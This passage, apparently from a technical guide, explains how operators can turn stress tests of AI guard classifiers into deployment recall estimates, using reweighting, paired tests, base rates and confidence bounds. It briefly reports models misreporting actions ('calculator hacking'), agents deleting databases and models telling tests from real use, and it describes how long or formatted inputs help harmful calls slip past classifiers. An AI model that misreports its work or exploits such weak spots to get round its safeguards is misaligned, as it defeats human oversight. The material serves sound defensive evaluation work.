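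Each agent normally had six tools. When the researchers added tools from unrelated fields, the ratio rose and then levelled off, at 1.97 with 24 tools and 2.00 with 36. They then repeated the test with more realistic catalogues, generating extra tools from the same field with longer schemas. The ratio again rose, from 3.60 with 10 tools to 4.21 with 15, and then levelled off, with no significant change at 20. This plateau was about twice as high as the first.

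Some of that gap comes from other differences between the tests. The second test used only two models and left out the most precise requests, on which agents rarely call extra tools. With the usual six tools, those two models averaged a ratio of 2.02 over all requests. If precise requests have a ratio of about 1, the average for the remaining requests is about 2.5. The like-for-like rise, from about 2.5 with six tools to 3.6 with 10, is then still large.

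Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher level to the added tools being related to the request, but the schemas also became longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. The researchers also created the richer schemas themselves, so the experiment compares two synthetic catalogues, one of them closer to real products. The result fits Liu's finding that similar statements distract a model far more than random words do. A tester who pads a banking agent's catalogue with smart-home tools may be using the least distracting filler available.

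### Format can look like length

Small models in Sakizli's study appeared to suffer badly from larger catalogues. This table shows their accuracy with JSON schemas and with a version that removed filler words and presented the schemas as text:

| | 10 tools | 20 tools | 50 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, JSON | 84% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B, shortened text | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B, JSON | 69% | 50% | 24% |
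| Gemma 3 4B, shortened text | 81% | 87% | 88% |

The JSON format caused the collapse, and removing words made things slightly worse. Sakizli also presented the full schemas as plain text, and on average both models did 7 to 9 points better with these than with shortened ones. Without that comparison, the JSON rows would look like a clear case of dilution, and the other rows would seem to prove that shorter schemas cure it.

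The effect of format can also change direction between models. When full schemas appeared as text in the prompt instead of going through the provider's own tool interface, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 20 to 23 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 16 to 26. An agent may receive its schemas through such an interface while its guard model reads them as text, so results from testing one format may not apply to the other.

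Format may affect probes as well, since they read a model's activations. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compares a model's activations when the same tool specification appears as a formatted schema and as flattened text. The average difference at layer $\ell$ of the model, for harmful or harmless requests $c$, is

$$R_c^{(\ell)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\left[h^{(\ell)}_{\text{schema}}(x)-h^{(\ell)}_{\text{text}}(x)\right]$$

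where $h(x)$ stands for the activations at the last token before the model starts to answer. The paper then measures how closely this difference lines up with the direction in the activations that is associated with refusing a request. It identifies the schema format as the main factor associated with a weakening of the model's internal signs of refusal.

This concerns an agent's tendency to refuse rather than a separate classifier, but a probe trained on ordinary conversations could lose accuracy for a similar reason when the same model receives formatted schemas. The comparison holds content fixed, which is a strength of the design, but flattening a schema probably also shortens it, so length may differ too.

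### What the operator has to measure

The operator should start by recording the inputs her classifier actually receives for a sample of calls. She can note the length of the schemas, the number of tools, the format, and whether any software filtered or cut the tool list. She needs the spread of lengths as well as the average. If half her calls carry 1,000 tokens of schemas and half carry 5,000, no call has the average length of 3,000.

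Next she can test the classifier at her own lengths, changing one feature of the catalogue at a time. Suppose she has 12 tools with schemas of about 250 tokens each:

| Test catalogue | Tools | Tokens per tool | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool in the call and one other | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| Her real catalogue | 12 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Her tools with fuller documentation | 12 | 500 | 6,000 |
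| Her tools plus 12 related ones | 24 | 250 | 6,000 |
| Her tools plus 12 unrelated ones | 24 | 250 | 6,000 |

The first two rows show whether her current catalogue is hurting the classifier's performance. The last three rows have the same length, so any difference in recall between them must have another cause. She should recheck the labels on her harmful and harmless calls, then run the same calls in every row.

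She doesn't have to invent the extra tools. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on training guard models, collected 9,136 tool specifications from public MCP servers. Its generated sessions used 5,078 different tools, but a fairly small group of popular tools accounted for a large share of the calls. If her traffic is similarly uneven, her overall recall will depend mostly on a few tools, and she should count how often her agents call each one so that she can weight the results later.

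For 15 sensitive tools, including ones for payments and shell commands, *StepGuard* also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool, so a classifier can't do well just by recognising a dangerous-sounding tool name. The operator could write test cases the same way for her own tools and report separate results for harm in the call, in a tool's description and in a tool's output. She should also include some long sessions, because *TraceSafe* suggests that a classifier might handle the same catalogue differently at step 15 than at step 1.

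If recall is about the same in the first two rows, the drop at 16,000 tokens does not affect her today. It could once she connects more tools, so she should rerun the test whenever her catalogue grows well beyond the lengths she has tested.

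## How can a stress-test result be turned into a deployment estimate?

Suppose the operator's classifier catches 90% of harmful calls with short schemas and 50% of those with long ones. If 80 of every 100 harmful calls that reach it have short schemas and 20 have long ones, it catches 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so its overall recall is 82%. The two catch rates can come from a stress test, but the proportions of harmful calls with short and long schemas have to come from the operator's own traffic.

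### Weighting each condition by its share

The same calculation works for any number of conditions. Let $R_k$ be the classifier's recall in condition $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of harmful deployment inputs in that condition. Deployment recall is then

$$R^*=\sum_k q_k R_k$$

This is exact if the operator uses the recalls from her own system. She hasn't measured those, so she substitutes the recalls from a test, which requires two assumptions. The equal-recall assumption is that recall within each condition is the same in the test as in deployment. The coverage assumption is that the test includes every condition that occurs in deployment.

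The table applies the formula to Qwen3Guard-Gen, with "controversial" answers counted as unsafe. The recalls come from *LongGuard*, in which Chen and colleagues padded short passages with Wikipedia text. Both mixes are invented, one for a chat product with mostly short messages and one for an agent that reads long documents.

| Length in words | Recall | Share of harmful inputs, chat | Share of harmful inputs, agent |
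|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.86% | 70% | 5% |
| 1,024 | 84.55% | 20% | 10% |
| 4,096 | 79.95% | 7% | 25% |
| 16,384 | 62.82% | 2% | 35% |
| 32,768 | 33.45% | 1% | 25% |
| **Estimated deployment recall** | | **85.6%** | **63.2%** |

Longer inputs lower recall by 2.3 points for the chat operator and 24.7 points for the agent operator, compared with recall at 256 words. Both losses are well below the test's headline fall of 54 points, which an operator would see only if all her harmful inputs grew from 256 words to 32,768. A plain average of the five recalls, 69.7%, would also be wrong for both operators because it describes traffic in which all five lengths are equally common.

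The mix can also change which classifier is better. In the same test, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's recall fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. Its estimated recall is slightly lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen's for the chat mix, at 82.9%, but much higher for the agent mix, at 77.4%. However, it would also give the agent operator more false alarms. If her harmless inputs had the same mix of lengths as her harmful ones, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard would flag 20% of the harmless inputs, and Qwen3Guard-Gen would flag 10%.

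Real inputs vary in length, so the estimate depends on how the operator rounds them to the five tested lengths. Suppose the agent operator's 35% covers everything from 4,096 to 16,384 words. In the table, all of these inputs count as 16,384 words long, which makes the estimate too low if recall falls steadily with length. Rounding every input down to the next tested length raises her estimate from 63.2% to 78.0%. The chat operator's estimate rises only from 85.6% to 87.2%.

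Sampling error in the test adds much less uncertainty, about 1.4 points either way for each estimate. The agent operator would therefore learn more from testing another length, such as 8,000 words, than from testing more passages at the same five lengths.

### Counting harmful inputs instead of all inputs

The shares in the formula describe harmful inputs, but an operator can easily count only her traffic as a whole, and nearly all of that is harmless. If $t_k$ is the share of all traffic in condition $k$ and $h_k$ is the fraction of that traffic that is harmful, the share she needs is

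$$q_k=\frac{t_k h_k}{\sum_j t_j h_j}$$

This equals $t_k$ only if harm is equally common in every condition. Suppose the chat mix describes all of the chat operator's traffic, and inputs of 16,384 words or more are ten times as likely to be harmful as shorter ones. The long inputs make up 3% of her traffic but 24% of her harmful inputs, and her estimated recall drops from 85.6% to 78.7%. She probably won't know how common harm is at each length until she audits some live traffic, but she can try several plausible values and see how much the estimate changes.

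### Choosing the conditions

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes a closely related problem in machine learning called covariate shift, in which a model meets a different mix of inputs from the one in its training data, but the relationship between each input and its correct output stays the same. The standard correction weights each case by its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one.

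If each of the five lengths makes up 20% of a test, the chat operator gives every 256-word case a weight of 0.70/0.20, or 3.5, and every 32,768-word case a weight of 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. The weighted average is again 85.6%.

The more finely she divides texts into conditions, the easier it is to meet the equal-recall assumption and the harder it is to meet the coverage assumption. Many classifiers always give the same verdict on the same text, so if she treated every exact text as its own condition, the equal-recall assumption would hold automatically. But the coverage assumption would fail, because her users won't send the researchers' exact texts. Grouping texts by length makes coverage easy, but the texts in a group can then differ in other ways that affect recall, such as whether the harmful passage is in code or in conversation.

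Recall also depends on where the harmful passage appears in the user prompt. When it came at the end, the guard models' average recall dropped from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. The newest message in a chat usually comes last, so a chat operator with long conversations should use the results for passages at the end rather than the recalls in the table, which are averages over all five positions.

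The inputs can only be subdivided so far before the recall estimates become too imprecise. Splitting the *LongGuard* inputs by length, position, kind of filler, and whether the harm is in a prompt or a response gives 160 combinations, with an average of 110 harmful inputs each. With that many inputs, a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) formalizes the coverage assumption that every input that can occur in the target setting has at least some minimum probability in the source data. If that minimum is tiny, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate and make it very noisy. If some inputs have no chance of appearing in the source data, more data of the same kind won't fix the estimate. The operator then needs further assumptions or has to settle for a range.

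### When length stands in for something else

Reweighting is much older than machine learning. Demographers have used it for about a century to carry results between populations of different ages. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when it works, using the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

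$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

where $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the person's age. The star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. This is the recall formula with people in place of harmful inputs and age in place of length.

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the outcome, but it tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why skill differs between the cities.

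Length may likewise be a proxy for the harmful share of the text. In *LongGuard*, long inputs are nearly always diluted with harmless text, but an operator's long harmful inputs might be harmful from start to finish. If recall depended only on the harmful share, her recall on those inputs would match the test's recall on short, undiluted texts, and reweighting by length would make her estimate too low.

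Suppose half of the agent operator's harmful inputs at the two longest lengths are of this kind, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Her estimated recall then rises from 63.2% to 72.0%, even with the same input lengths. But the classifier might also catch fewer five-word commands in 16,000-word sessions than the table implies, because these commands are more diluted than most of the passages that Chen and colleagues used.

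A better test would measure recall for each combination of length and harmful share. The operator would then need to know how common each combination is among her harmful inputs. Measuring this is harder than counting words because somebody has to find the harmful part first. If she can't measure this, she should at least state her assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

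### Bounds for an unknown mix

An operator who knows only part of her mix can still calculate a range. Suppose 80% of her harmful inputs have at most 1,024 words, none has more than 32,768, and recall falls as length increases. In the worst case, the 80% all have 1,024 words and the other 20% all have 32,768, so her recall with Qwen3Guard-Gen is at least

$$0.80\times 84.55\%+0.20\times 33.45\%=74.3\%$$

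In the best case, the 80% have 256 words and the rest have just over 1,024, which gives 87.2%. This assumes that recall on texts shorter than 256 words is no higher than at 256. If she needs a recall of at least 70%, she already knows that the classifier meets it. If she needs 80%, she has to find out more about her long inputs. If she learned that only 5% of her harmful inputs exceed 4,096 words, the lower bound would rise to 81.3%.

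The assumption that recall falls with length doesn't hold for every classifier. Nemotron Guard V2's recall, for example, rose again at the longest lengths. For such a classifier, the operator should use the lowest recall measured in the relevant range, though recall could be even lower at an untested length.

If a share $u$ of her harmful inputs falls in conditions that nobody tested, recall on those inputs could be anything from 0% to 100%. With $R$ as the estimated recall on the rest, her overall recall is between

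$$(1-u)R \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)R+u$$

For instance, if 10% of the chat operator's harmful inputs are in a language missing from the test, her estimate of 85.6% becomes a range from 77% to 87%.

### When users can choose the condition

The calculation so far treats the mix as fixed, like the ages of New Yorkers. Formal work on guard models often does the same. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the miss rate over labelled inputs drawn independently from one unknown distribution. But someone trying to get harmful text past a classifier doesn't choose inputs at random. If they find a condition in which the classifier performs badly and can create it, they will probably use it again.

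*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies people who adapt to a model's decisions. The weight on an input $x$ then depends on the deployed model $h$:

$$\omega_x(h)=\frac{P_{D(h)}(X=x)}{P_{D_S}(X=x)}$$

Each weight is the input's probability once people have responded to $h$, divided by its probability in the original data. Reweighting remains correct if the operator knows these weights. But she can't get them from traffic recorded under her old classifier, because installing a new one may change what people send.

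A simple model shows how much this matters. If a fraction $a$ of harmful inputs comes from users who have found the classifier's weakest condition, and the rest follow the usual mix, recall is

$$R^*=(1-a)\sum_k q_kR_k+a\min_k R_k$$

Qwen3Guard-Gen's recall on the chat mix is 85.6% when $a$ is zero, 80.4% when it is 10% and 33.5% when every such user has found the weak spot. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard has a lower average recall on this mix but a much higher worst-case recall, so it has the higher recall of the two once $a$ exceeds about 7%.

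The minimum should cover only conditions that users can create. If the operator's product rejects anything over 4,096 words, the lowest relevant recall in the table is 80%. A limit like this can protect the operator more than a small improvement in average recall, though it also inconveniences people with long harmless documents. When users choose their inputs, recall in the worst feasible condition tested is a better guide than average recall, but untested conditions could be worse.

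The traffic mix also changes even when no single user finds a weak spot. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on adapting and monitoring safety classifiers, treats the traffic distribution as shifting as usage evolves and adversaries adapt. An estimate based on last year's mix might be badly out of date.

### Forecasts that researchers later checked

Researchers rarely publish a forecast of this kind and then compare it with what happened. The best example comes from OpenAI, though it concerns misbehaviour by chat models rather than misses by classifiers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next response, and measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They compared these rates with those in real traffic after GPT-5.4's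 release.

The researchers also made forecasts from a stress test for nine of the categories. The test used real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, so its failure rates couldn't serve directly as estimates for ordinary traffic. For each category, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier models' test results to their rates in real use, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast. This method works without knowing the mix of inputs, but it requires a record of past deployments. The study covers only four deployments, so each line was fitted to at most three earlier models.

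The simulated conversations gave the more accurate forecast in six of the nine categories. When misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time in comparable categories. Although the stress test used real prompts, it was correct only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than predicting that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

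Williams and colleagues split the errors into two parts that correspond roughly to the operator's two inputs. They measured the error from the test environment by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. They measured the error from the mix by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on old and new conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the environment error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

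This suggests that an operator should reproduce the real setup exactly, including the classifier's prompt, its input limit and any filters that run first, before putting much effort into refining the mix. But the two sets of conversations came from successive versions of the same product, so their mixes were probably quite similar. When the researchers instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error across models grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Inputs invented by researchers could easily differ from real traffic more than those chats did.

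### How many flags are correct

Even an accurate recall estimate doesn't tell the operator how many of her flags will be correct. That also depends on the false alarm rate $f$ and on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all inputs that are harmful:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi R^*}{\pi R^*+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 85% and the false alarm rate is 0.5%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 85 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless inputs, so only about 1.7% of its flags are correct. The table changes one figure at a time:

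| Base rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 0.05% | 14.5% |
| 8 in 100 | 85% | 0.5% | 93.7% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would help far more than achieving perfect recall, which would make little difference. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to soon ignore every alarm.

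The last row of the table uses the 8% base rate from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical behaviour. The paper reports how many flags would be correct at that rate rather than at the rate in its own test set, which is good practice. It also states that 8% is a rate of malicious requests from users, used as a stand-in for the rate of bad behaviour by models. An operator who used this figure when her true rate was 1 in 10,000 would expect very few false alarms, but nearly all her flags would be false alarms.

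The false alarm rate has to be reweighted separately, using the mix of harmless inputs in deployment. On the harmless texts in *LongGuard*, Qwen3Guard-Gen's false alarm rate at 256 words was 15%. At that rate, if one in 10,000 of the chat operator's inputs were harmful, only about one flag in 1,800 would be correct. But some of those texts come from collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the rate on ordinary messages is probably much lower.

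The expected number of failures depends on which outputs count as failures, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows for language models. With 100 harmful inputs a month and the chat mix, Qwen3Guard-Gen would miss about 14 if the "controversial" label counts as unsafe and about 48 if it counts as safe. An operator whose software lets controversial inputs through should plan for about 48 misses a month.

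### What a test with no failures can show

When a classifier misses nothing, the estimated miss rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about $3/n$ after zero misses in $n$ cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30.

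The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If a classifier catches all 200 harmful calls in a test, the overall bound on its miss rate is 1.5%. If only ten of those calls had long schemas, the exact formula with $n=10$ gives a bound of 26% for long schemas. In a deployment where most harmful calls have long schemas, the classifier could miss a large share of them despite missing none in the test.

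Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a test needs before a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs, is strong evidence. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate. A clean result favours the lower rate, and does so strongly if the test used enough prompts. Red-team evaluations try to make a model produce harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier's misses.

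| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds in favour of the lower rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench's 520 requests are enough for all three purposes at a harm rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. Tests of this size are therefore useful for studying common failures but provide very little information about rare ones.

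Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, with 1.4 times as much evidence at a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a tester would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. As Kaur notes, when a rate is compared with half that rate, a single failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate only if it is below about 0.27%.

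The sample sizes assume independent trials, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If prompts come in families of $m$ and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For example, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, give about as much information as 274 independent prompts, which is fewer than the 299 required in the table. The effective sample is even smaller when a human tester adapts each attempt to the previous answer. Kaur counts the whole series as one trial, however many attempts it contains.

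Even a very large independent sample is evidence only about the distribution it came from. A classifier could catch everything in the test and miss nearly everything in deployment if the inputs it misses are ones the test almost never includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

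## How should an evaluation keep the failure and its size apart?

An operator who relies on somebody else's stress test has to assume that the result applies to her own system. Running her own test lets her measure some of what she would otherwise have to assume. Suppose she has read that recall fell from 90% to 50% with 16,000-token tool schemas, and wants to know what happens at the lengths her own agents use. She should make most of her decisions about the test before she sees any results, which could otherwise influence her choice of cases, threshold and comparison.

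### Decide which claim to test

The operator first decides which of the five claims she needs, from "the failure can occur" to "it causes this many extra misses a month". In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend the same first step for researchers studying logs, the records of what an agent received and did, because the goal determines how much proof they need. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. To show that a behaviour predicts success in real use, researchers need a labelling method that rarely misses the behaviour and rarely reports it when it is absent.

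To show that a safety classifier can fail, the operator can try harmful calls until it misses one. She needs a separate set of cases to measure the size of the failure, because cases chosen because the classifier missed them would exaggerate it.

Suppose it would be worth shortening her tool documentation if longer schemas lowered recall by at least 5 points at the lengths her agents reach. She needs a claim about the size of the drop, and she knows that 5 points would change her decision.

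### Take the test lengths from real traffic

Next she records the schema length of 10,000 calls. The median is 3,000 tokens, the 90th percentile is 5,000 and the 99th is 9,000. She tests all three lengths, along with 16,000 tokens as an extreme. A small sample would be enough to estimate the median but not the 99th percentile, because only about one call in 100 is longer than that.

She writes 200 harmful calls and runs each one at every length, adding tools from the same field to lengthen the schemas. These results are invented:

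| Schema length in tokens | Place in her traffic | Harmful calls caught, out of 200 | Fall in recall from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Median | 170 | |
| 5,000 | 90th percentile | 164 | 3 points |
| 9,000 | 99th percentile | 150 | 10 points |
| 16,000 | Longer than any recorded call | 118 | 26 points |

The extreme length makes the failure easy to see and warns her what could happen if she connects many more tools. It is a poor guide to her present losses. Suppose her harmful calls have the same lengths as the rest of her traffic, and recall falls steadily with length. Then half of them lose nothing compared with the median, 40% lose at most 3 points, 9% lose at most 10 and 1% lose at most 26. The average loss is at most

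$$0.40\times 3+0.09\times 10+0.01\times 26\approx 2.4\text{ points}$$

which is about an eleventh of the fall at 16,000 tokens. Percentiles are convenient test levels because they provide the weights for this calculation.

Researchers often choose their test cases with less care. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. About 39% relied at least partly on readily available data, while 17% used some random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most of these benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or coding rather than the accuracy of safety classifiers, but a convenient sample causes the same difficulty in both.

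### Compare each call with itself

Because the operator ran the same 200 calls at every length, she can count how many verdicts changed. Between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, the classifier lost 26 calls that it had caught and gained 6 that it had missed:

| | Caught at 9,000 tokens | Missed at 9,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at 3,000 tokens | 144 | 26 | 170 |
| Missed at 3,000 tokens | 6 | 24 | 30 |
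| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If $b$ is the number lost, $c$ the number gained and $n$ the number of pairs, the fall in recall and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a fall of 10 points in recall, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. If the classifier were equally likely to gain or lose a call, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur about once in 1,900 tests. Longer schemas of this kind almost certainly lower recall on calls like these. The fall is probably above her 5-point limit, though the interval extends slightly below it.

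Pairing makes the estimate more precise. With 200 calls at one length and 200 different calls at the other, the same recall figures would give an interval from 2.2 to 17.8. She would need about 420 calls at each length to match the precision of 200 pairs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a paper on how test conditions change measured safety, also recommends pairing across formats. It reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 points between formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the gap. The operator should therefore test the classifier with schemas in the format it receives in deployment.

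She should then recheck the labels of the 32 calls whose verdicts changed, because wrong labels can greatly affect results. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test where agents act as an airline's customer service staff. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that agents succeeded in all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the removed tasks. This would be expected if the tasks were broken, but the researchers began their search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, and removing failed tasks raises the average even if some of them were sound. To avoid a similar bias, the operator should also check a random sample of the 168 calls whose verdicts stayed the same, ideally without knowing the verdicts.

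### Include harmless calls and fix the threshold

The operator also tests 400 harmless calls. The classifier flags 20 of them at 3,000 tokens and 22 at 9,000, because 8 false alarms are new and 6 disappear. The false alarm rate rises by half a percentage point, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3 points. If she handles 10,000 calls a day, nearly all harmless, the upper end would mean about 230 extra false alarms a day. Harmless calls are easy to find in her logs, and testing 4,000 of them would narrow the margin of error from 1.8 points to about 0.6.

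She should choose the threshold before the test, using separate cases. If she lowered it after seeing the results, until the classifier again caught 170 of the calls at 9,000 tokens, she could report that recall hadn't fallen. The classifier's decline would then show up only in the false alarm rate. Finding out whether a new threshold would fix the problem is worthwhile, but it requires a second test with new cases. She also has to decide before the test how to count any "controversial" answers.

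### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 4.6 to 15.4 reflects only the uncertainty from randomly drawing 200 calls from a larger pool of similar ones. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) call this statistical validity and distinguish it from internal, external and construct validity. Like the interval around the earlier 40-point drop, this interval doesn't account for different attackers or tools, and more test calls wouldn't change that.

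Different filler could easily produce a result outside the interval. Suppose the operator repeats the comparison between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens with two other kinds of filler. Recall falls by 4 points with unrelated tools and by 15 with fuller documentation for her existing tools. If she treats these two and the original filler as a random sample of what she might add in future, the 95% interval for the average fall runs from about −4 to 23 points. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because she chose the three kinds by hand.

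Testing more calls with the same three fillers would hardly help her predict the effect of the next set of tools she connects. Ten fillers with 60 calls each would help more, and would take the same number of runs as three fillers with 200 calls each. But she would measure the fall for each filler less precisely, so the better design depends on whether she wants to study one known change or prepare for unknown ones.

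The interval also doesn't apply to other deployments. Another operator would need to repeat the test or argue that the differences between the two systems don't matter.

### Predict the result on real calls

Tests on constructed calls can't show whether constructed calls are a good substitute for real ones. König and colleagues make this point about training language models, where researchers run experiments on small models to decide how to train large ones. In one case, developers accurately predicted a large model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But other predictions failed when the training data changed, and König and colleagues argue that only experiments at the larger scale can show whether a prediction holds there.

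The operator should therefore add a small set of real harmful calls. Suppose her security team has 40 from past incidents. She leaves out any that were found only because this classifier flagged them, since it would probably catch them again and its recall would look too high.

Another reason to use real inputs is that a guard model could respond differently to constructed calls simply because they have a recognisable style. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes a related problem in general-purpose models, which now more often distinguish between tests and real use.

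Before running the classifier on the real calls, she writes down a prediction. Based on the constructed calls, she expects a recall of 83%, or about 33 out of 40. If the true recall is exactly 83%, the classifier would catch between 28 and 37 about 95% of the time. If it catches only 24, her prediction has failed, and she shouldn't use the constructed calls to estimate recall in deployment. Without a written prediction, she might have described the same result as rough agreement, because the classifier still caught most of the calls.

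Catching 33 of the 40 calls would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because the true recall could still be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Forty calls are also too few to confirm a 10-point fall. If she lengthened their schemas and verdicts changed at the same rate as before, the margin of error on the fall would be about 12 points. A small real set can still expose a large error in a prediction.

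If the prediction fails, she can look for the reason and improve the constructed calls. She then needs new real calls to test the improved version, because she adjusted it to fit the first 40.

### Report five separate results

The operator can now report each claim on its own line, so that strong evidence for one doesn't lend support to another. If she caught 24 of the 40 real calls, her report might look like this:

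| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Existence | The classifier caught 26 harmful calls with 3,000-token schemas and missed them with 9,000-token schemas. The misses recurred when we repeated the test. |
| Cause | Only the schemas differed within each pair. We did not separate the effect of length from the effect of the added tools' content. |
| Direction across settings | Recall fell with all three kinds of added text, though the 4-point fall with unrelated tools could be chance. We tested one classifier. |
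| Size under stated conditions | Recall fell by 10 points (95% interval 4.6 to 15.4) on 200 constructed calls when we added related tools. The false alarm rate rose by 0.5 points (−1.3 to 2.3). We fixed the threshold beforehand. |
| Deployment estimate | Not estimated. We don't know how long the schemas are in real harmful calls, and recall on 40 real calls was well below our prediction. |

The operator can write "not estimated" rather than leave the line empty, because readers may fill an empty line with the nearest available figure, which here is the 10-point fall. She could instead give a conditional estimate, such as the average loss of at most 2.4 points, as long as she states that it assumes harmful calls have the same lengths as other calls and behave like the constructed ones.

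Researchers often leave out the information that several of these lines require. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 34% explicitly stated which risks they didn't cover. They recommend calling a test result an "observed rate" instead of a "probability", because readers may take a probability to apply outside the test.

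They also offer a simple way to estimate how often a model will produce harmful content in use. For each kind of request, they multiply the share that the model failed to refuse in a test by that kind's share of real chatbot queries. For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests for sexual content, and such requests made up 5.93% of real queries, so the estimate is about 1.15% of all queries. For violent and extremist content, the corresponding figures are 15.2%, 0.79% and 0.12%.

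The main table in their paper swaps the refusal rates and final estimates of these two categories, so violent content appears to be the larger problem. An appendix lists them correctly. A careful reader could find the mistake because the table includes both numbers that go into each estimate, which is a good reason for the operator to report both of hers. The method also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on test requests of the same kind.

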